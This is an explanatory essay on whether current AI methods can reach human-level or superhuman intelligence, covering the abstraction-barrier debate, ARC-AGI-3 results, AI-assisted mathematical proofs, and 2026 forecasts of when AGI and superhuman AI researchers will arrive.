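The forecast for long tasks went out of date fastest. It assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, but it has since doubled about twice as fast. Adaptability has changed least, although some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. AISI suggested watching for models that adjust their own parameters in response to new information, and for such methods to move from lab demonstrations into ordinary use.

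### Does AGI need hands?

None of these tests includes physical work, such as wiring a house or caring for a patient. Gubrud's definition of AGI would include an electrician's work, while most newer definitions cover only cognitive tasks.

Aschenbrenner pointed out that automating AI research doesn't require robots. In chemistry or biology, agents could design experiments and instruct human technicians, but the number of technicians would limit how many experiments a laboratory could run, however many agents were planning them. Capable robots would raise that limit, but somebody would have to build each one, whereas a company can copy an agent in moments.

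## New concepts and the limits of current methods

Most attempts to fix AI systems' weak memory and their limitation to short tasks keep the same basic method. Developers train a large neural network mostly on text that people have written, then add further training, notes and tools. Some researchers think this method can't produce a system as general as a person, because people sometimes form ideas that nobody has written down.

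### The abstraction barrier

The *abstraction barrier* is the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human writing cannot get beyond human concepts. It comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*. As Genewein and colleagues present it, the argument has roughly three steps:

1. Today's models get their concepts, such as force and causality, from human writing.
2. New basic concepts have to come from contact with the world. Somebody extracts them from raw observations and tests them.
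3. So models can recombine human concepts but cannot go beyond them.

The first step is mostly true, but less so every year. Genewein and colleagues report that later training, much of it reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, has started to use as much computing power as the original training on text, or more. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from which attempts succeed, so it may learn things that were never in any text.

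Models also seem to have some associations that people lack. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers taught a model a new word for a pattern in some data and asked it to describe the word. Some of its descriptions seemed odd to people but worked as synonyms for the model. Such synonyms are still far from being useful scientific concepts.

The second step fits physics better than mathematics. Imaginary numbers came out of work on equations, not observation. People also get most of their concepts from other people. Lupyan (2026) points out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence* that human knowledge goes far beyond personal experience largely because of language. A few scientists have still added something new, even though they inherited nearly everything they knew.

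The conclusion also assumes that models have no contact with the world and can't get any. Chess is a small counterexample. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from it and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on chess puzzles. So a neural network can form concepts that experts lack if it has a world to explore. Chess is an easy case, though, because its rules are exact and practice games are quick and easy to run.

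Lerchner himself goes further, arguing that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without an "experiencing agent" to connect symbols with physical reality. If he is right, cameras and laboratories would not help a machine that has no experiences. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) traces this argument to earlier critics such as John Searle, but the dispute it describes is about whether computation can produce consciousness. A machine that experiences nothing might still find a concept that improves predictions, and a laboratory could use that concept.

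### Could a model have discovered relativity?

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. They imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with no scientific knowledge from Isaac Newton onward. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

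That is surely right, but no person could have done it either. More than two centuries of measurement and mathematics separate Newton's laws from general relativity. The example shows that the model would need more information, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could form concepts.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested a fairer test: train a model on nothing written after about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The main ideas and observations he needed were available by then. Einstein had realised that a person in free fall feels no weight, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein put these together without a new experiment, which counts against a strict reading of the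 second step, at least for someone who can read about other people's observations.

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They gave it examples of programs in Python, a language that appeared 60 years later, and asked it to write others. It succeeded mainly at one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In one case it changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

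This is a sensible generalisation from a few examples, but nowhere near a new theory. The model is also a poor stand-in for a current one, which trains on perhaps a hundred times as much text. Nobody can close that gap, because people had not written enough by 1931. It is also hard to keep later information out of the training text, since a later editor's introduction to an old book can reveal what happened next.

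If a model passed Hassabis's test, that would convincingly show that the barrier does not exist. Failure would be harder to interpret, because thousands of physicists could read the same papers as Einstein, and nearly all of them would have failed too.

### Three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, which help to state what the barrier would rule out. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, as a composer does when writing a new fugue. *Transformative* creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. One of Boden's examples is the chemist August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists thought such molecules were open chains.

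Two mathematical results from 2026 are good test cases. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that use polynomials to move every point in space. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the rule can be undone near any point. According to the conjecture, another polynomial rule could then undo it everywhere at once. By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three dimensions, a rule that meets the condition but sends different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

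The other result concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős raised in 1946. He conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed exponent above 1. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements of points built from algebraic number theory. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

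The Jacobian counterexample is exploratory, because mathematicians had known since 1939 exactly what a counterexample would have to look like. The Erdős result is closer to combinational, since it applies advanced number theory to a question about points and distances, though Erdős had used simpler number theory on the same problem. Both results overturned a belief, but neither is transformative, because mathematicians already had every concept needed to state them.

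It is harder to tell whether the year's largest proofs contain new concepts. People are still working out what is in the 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis, which could contain a new concept that no one has recognised.

Most human researchers would do no better by this standard. They spend their careers combining and exploring, and very few ever change the rules of their field. A system could therefore match an ordinary trained researcher without being able to do transformative work. Genewein and colleagues seem to agree, because they list the barrier among the obstacles between AGI and ASI and suggest that it might cap a single system at about human level.

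### Games without instructions

The computer scientist François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar problems. The newest is ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions on which the best models of spring 2026 scored below 1%. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test has 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words or cultural symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures that pursue goals.

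The scoring squares the ratio of human actions to the AI's, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for a level. Later levels count for more, and a system that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level.

The baseline comes from tests in which ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, and set each level's baseline near the median number of actions taken by those who completed that level. Humans can therefore solve all the games in the sense that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. An average person would fail to finish some of them and score less than 100%.

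AI scores rose very quickly after the launch in March. The July figure below is from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The GPT-6 Astra figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows are from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
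| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

Between moves, a model in the standard set-up keeps only the notes it chose to write. The developer's memory features also preserve the model's earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the near-perfect score should be credited to this surrounding software, or *harness*.

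The objection would be serious if the software contained hints about the games, but its memory features are general and worked on games OpenAI had not seen. By contrast, an earlier harness that researchers had tailored to a few games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The memory features let the model remember what it was thinking a move ago, as people do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain from the same kind of memory with an older model. Whether the credit goes to the model or to its memory hardly matters for the dispute about methods, because developers can now build both.

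GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, though its best run cost about $340 a game. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track objects and plan moves. This is some evidence against the abstraction barrier, since nobody had described the games to it in words. But the games are made of familiar ideas such as objects and gravity, so a player has to discover which ideas apply and how they fit together, which in Boden's terms is combination and exploration.

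A high score could also come from practice on similar games. The foundation believes frontier models had absorbed a good deal of material from the two earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' colour code although nobody had given it the code. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI trained its models on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3.

### What Chollet and LeCun want instead

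Chollet defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. He has long criticized the focus on language models, and has said that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

His position has since become more specific. The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, accepts that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and an exact check on their answers. It argues that their reasoning, unlike human reasoning, remains tied to that knowledge, and that efficient adaptation leading to a paradigm shift is still well out of reach. The paper dates from April, before the high scores. In December, according to Faisal, the foundation acknowledged that AI can work through open problems once people have formalised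 them. The foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, is about the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea rather than applying a known one.

Chollet would say that his tests were always meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so the series needs a new one whenever AI closes part of that gap. That is a fair answer to any critics who suspect him of moving the goalposts, but it also means that no single score in the series can settle whether AGI has arrived.

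Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to found AMI Labs. He thinks language models are useful but will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his view, a system should learn a *world model* from video and other sensory data, and use it to predict the consequences of its actions and plan. The model should predict abstract features of a scene and ignore details such as the movement of every leaf. He also dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialised rather than general.

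LeCun supports this by comparing what a child sees with what a language model reads. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10^14 bytes in total. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens receives about the same number of bytes, in text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But raw bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns, since most of each image repeats the last one and blind children also develop general intelligence. Children also learn to talk from far fewer words than a model reads, which is a more persuasive argument.

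In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) also argues that intelligence involves far more than language, and recommends combining language with programs that reason about probabilities. None of these critics rejects neural networks entirely. LeCun's world models are neural networks, and Chollet wants to use neural networks to guide a search for programs.

### Extending the present method

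Genewein and colleagues agree with the critics that more text and larger models alone will not produce AGI. They describe a fairly broad consensus that even today's full training process is not enough. But they distinguish evolving the current method, for example by adding memory or continual learning, from a paradigm shift such as a completely new architecture. They think evolution might lead smoothly to AGI and beyond.

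The history of the ARC tests supports them. Language models without a reasoning stage have done badly on the first test for years. Scores rose sharply when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. That idea began in research outside OpenAI on prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later used it in o1. Letting models keep memory between moves similarly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he regards Astra's shorthand as vindication. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works or how robust this ability is, and he expects it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

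*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built from an open language model that test short sequences of moves and write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs to files. The agents learned about each new game only through their context and these files. The best version scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. This partly addresses the point about secrecy, because it shows that a language model with notes and tools can score well on this test without secret methods.

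Some weaknesses may need a bigger change to fix. Genewein and colleagues mention one that can arise when a model learns to act from records of other people's actions. Suppose a model imitates doctors who sound confident because they have seen a scan. It may sound equally confident without seeing one, then treat its own confident statement as evidence about the patient. This and related problems have eased with each generation of models, but nobody knows whether the improvement will continue.

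The dispute is partly about what "the current method" means. If it means only predicting human text, the critics were right that it was not enough, because developers had to add a great deal to it. With those additions, it has passed several tests that critics expected it to fail. A forecast depends mainly on whether closing the remaining gap requires a new idea, and the evidence from games and theorems does not settle that.

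### If every copy has the same barrier

Genewein and colleagues suggest that a group of agents could become superhuman even if the barrier keeps each member near human level. That is plausible for research that uses existing concepts, as most research does. A million agents could prove theorems, combine methods from distant fields and test known ideas on new materials. For transformative work, it matters a great deal whether the barrier makes new concepts impossible or only rare.

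A million agents will form no new concepts if each agent's chance of forming one is zero, but if one serious attempt in 100,000 succeeds, a million attempts will produce about ten. A single agent would look much the same in both cases, so a laboratory may not be able to tell which case it is in by testing individual models.

The laboratory would also have to recognise the ten good ideas among a million attempts. Even rare mistakes by its reviewers could let through far more bad ideas than good ones, as with errors in an automatic scorer. Reviewers that are copies of the same model might do worse, because a new concept can look like an error to anyone who judges it by the old concepts.

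If the agents could not form new concepts at all, people would have to supply them. The agents could work out the consequences of each concept far faster than human researchers in a field could, but would then have to wait for the next one. Connecting the agents to instruments might remove this limit, but they could then learn only as fast as experiments could be run.

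## Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

Forecasters have to estimate dates while the disputes about judgement, memory and new concepts are still unsettled. The best-known forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones:

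- *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR): roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI): AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel estimated when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

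Demis Hassabis gave a date between these two in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO*.

| Forecaster | When made | Milestone | Date | Method and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Trends, a model and judgement; no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same |
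| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI, with no stated test | About 2030, possibly 2029 | Personal judgement |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI as the institute defined it | Median 2047 | Survey; assumes it happens before 2100 |
| AI experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as the institute defined it | Median 2050 | The same |

Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also revised its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

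Someone could expect an SAR in 2027 and the institute's AGI much later without contradiction. The institute's AGI has to excel at every desk job, at a price employers might pay, while an SAR has to do only one job inside one company.

### What the panel's 2050 means

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The 2050 date applies only if it does. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

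The experts still expect AI to matter a great deal before then. On average, they gave a 70% chance that it will be at least as important as electricity by 2040.

The institute polled the panel between 20 April and 11 May, about six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. One of the panel's shorter-term forecasts looked too slow before the survey closed. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but on 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

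The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the horizon had kept doubling every 129 days from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, it would have reached eight hours in about October 2026. A new poll would probably give earlier dates for AGI too, but perhaps not much earlier. A panelist who thinks the last few occupations will be the hardest to automate has little reason to change their date because of progress on software tasks.

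### From coding speed to a date

The AI Futures Project uses a model with an earlier milestone, the *Automated Coder*. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also give a simpler calculation that uses only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates in August were:

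1. AI makes software engineers 2 times as fast.
2. The gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles every five months.
3. An Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times.

The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, that is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. With five-month doublings, a starting speed-up of 1.2 instead of 2 would delay it to about May 2029.

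The full model also covers the rest of a researcher's job. It adds together the coding labour of human programmers and AI agents, so using more or faster agents mainly lets the company run experiments sooner. Computing power for those experiments follows a fixed projection.

In the model, research judgement, or *research taste*, multiplies what the company learns from its experiments. Someone with twice as much taste gets the same result from half the computing power. In August, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that a top researcher has about four times as much taste as a median one. Extra copies of an agent with median taste add coding labour, but their judgement is still that of a median researcher.

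Better AI then speeds up research, which produces better AI. In the August version, this loop is slightly slower because it includes the time needed to train a new model with each improved method.

### Why the forecast moved in November

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

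They responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and compared the result with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Predicted date of SAR | Does AI speed research up further? |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 | No |
| The share of Anthropic's research that AI does keeps rising | Late 2027 | No |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up keep growing | Mid-2028 | No |
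| Full model, keeping only matching simulations | February 2027 | Yes |

The methods agree fairly well, but most of them use data from Anthropic, so those would share any error in how the company measures its progress.

Keeping only the matching simulations also assumes that METR's figure is correct, although METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3-fold. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the acceleration really were that high, and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who started with the model's 4% should then raise the probability to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues went much further because they concluded that the model was wrong, though they have not worked out why.

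In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2025 gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### The same forecast without the speed-up

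The first row of the table assumes no *further* speed-up, but the recent rate already includes the help AI gives today. July or September 2027 is 8 or 10 months after November 2026. Without AI's 1.7-fold contribution, the same progress would take about 14 or 17 months, so an SAR would arrive in January or April 2028.

This delays the forecast by only about half a year, because Lifland and colleagues think little progress remains. The full model's earlier date, February 2027, doesn't isolate the effect of further speed-up either, because its matching simulations usually also start with better research taste. In the median case, that taste equals a median researcher's.

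The speed-up matters much more to someone who thinks human-level AI is far away. If 24 years of progress at the ordinary pace remained in 2026, AI would reach human level in 2050. Permanently doubling the pace in 2026 would move that date to 2038. If the pace kept increasing, the date would be earlier still. Cotra points out that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year.

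The AI Futures Project's forecasts have depended heavily on their assumption about how much AI will speed up research before coding is fully automated. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the new model assumed a smaller speedup.

### How fast is research judgement improving?

*TasteVal* gives the AI Futures Project some of its best evidence on research taste. In this test, 20 models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight problems in AI research. The same coding agent carried out every model's experiments, so a model could not make up for poor choices with good programming. The human baseline was the best expert attempt at each problem.

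The best model, Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing power than that baseline to reach the same score, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Whether a forecast based on these experiments uses a fast or slow trend therefore depends on which measure the forecaster chooses.

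TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. In *TASTE*, models did little better than guessing when judging which research proposal was stronger.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed the AI Futures Project's model to allow for this difference. The changed version splits judgement into two skills. One is knowing which results from small experiments will hold in large ones, which a laboratory can check. The other is knowing whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves by only 0.5, it arrives in February 2029.

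Both rates are guesses. But a skill that improves six times more slowly delays the result by only 20 months, because faster progress elsewhere makes up for much of it. A forecaster would have to assume an obstacle that is much harder to overcome to move the forecast from 2027 to 2050 this way.

### Does the acceleration point to superintelligence?

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but rejects the dates that Lifland and colleagues infer from it. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't show how quickly an SAR would lead to TED-AI, which needs skills from every other field. People who forecast later dates usually doubt that step, so METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds about it.

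Tadepalli also thinks AI's contribution may be smaller than it looks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, twice the usual computing power for experiments would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

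Finally, Tadepalli doubts that AI could have made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the figure from an earlier calculation of Tadepalli's. If the duplication exponent is 0.5, that speedup is worth as much as having 49 times as many people, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. This implies that the latest models make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast.

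That comparison understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. GPT-5.2 also comes from a different company. But the question makes people think about what they would give up, which may give more realistic answers than asking how many times faster they feel.

### Slow institutions and fast laboratories

The effects of an AI capability can arrive later than the capability itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set by how fast people and organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that safety-critical fields adopt new methods decades after their invention.

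Kapoor and colleagues give slow clinical trials as one example, but they treat such delays as problems to solve rather than permanent limits. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently.

This argument applies less to AI research inside a laboratory. A laboratory can let an agent edit its training code without persuading a hospital or waiting for a regulator. Its staff are unusually willing to try new tools, and they can reorganize their work around agents within months. An SAR could therefore arrive and speed up AI research well before most companies have changed how they work.

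Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt that this is close. They tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The lack of friction inside laboratories doesn't remove this doubt, which is about the agents' ability.

Slow adoption of AI could also delay the later milestone, TED-AI. Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin cites, argues that in most fields other than programming, the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If so, hospitals and law firms that were slow to adopt AI would slow its progress, however fast the laboratory's own research became.

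### How earlier forecasts did

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months usually took 6 to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

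In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, although its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Predictions about jobs, by contrast, have often expected change too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts one success and four failures among five well-known predictions. The successful prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the failures concerned work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The website is anonymous and the predictions it covers are unusually bold, so its success rate means little. Still,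 the results are consistent with the view that AI can pass a test long before it changes a profession.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, their most likely year, though their median dates were later. The project graded its own scenario in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The result depends on the measure. Naam calculates that at an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons are more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for real work.

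In August, AI's contribution to research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's estimate to mean that it was five months ahead. Progress probably didn't change that much in three months, so at least one of the two estimates was probably badly wrong. The November forecast depends heavily on the second.

Kokotajlo has moved his forecast both earlier and later since the scenario appeared. The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and the second and third come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

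| When made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |

An SAR is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so the forecast moved further in 2026 than the dates alone suggest. Eli Lifland's forecast changed even more. His median for TED-AI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, and a year later he and his colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Swings this large suggest that the next few months of evidence could move the dates by years again.
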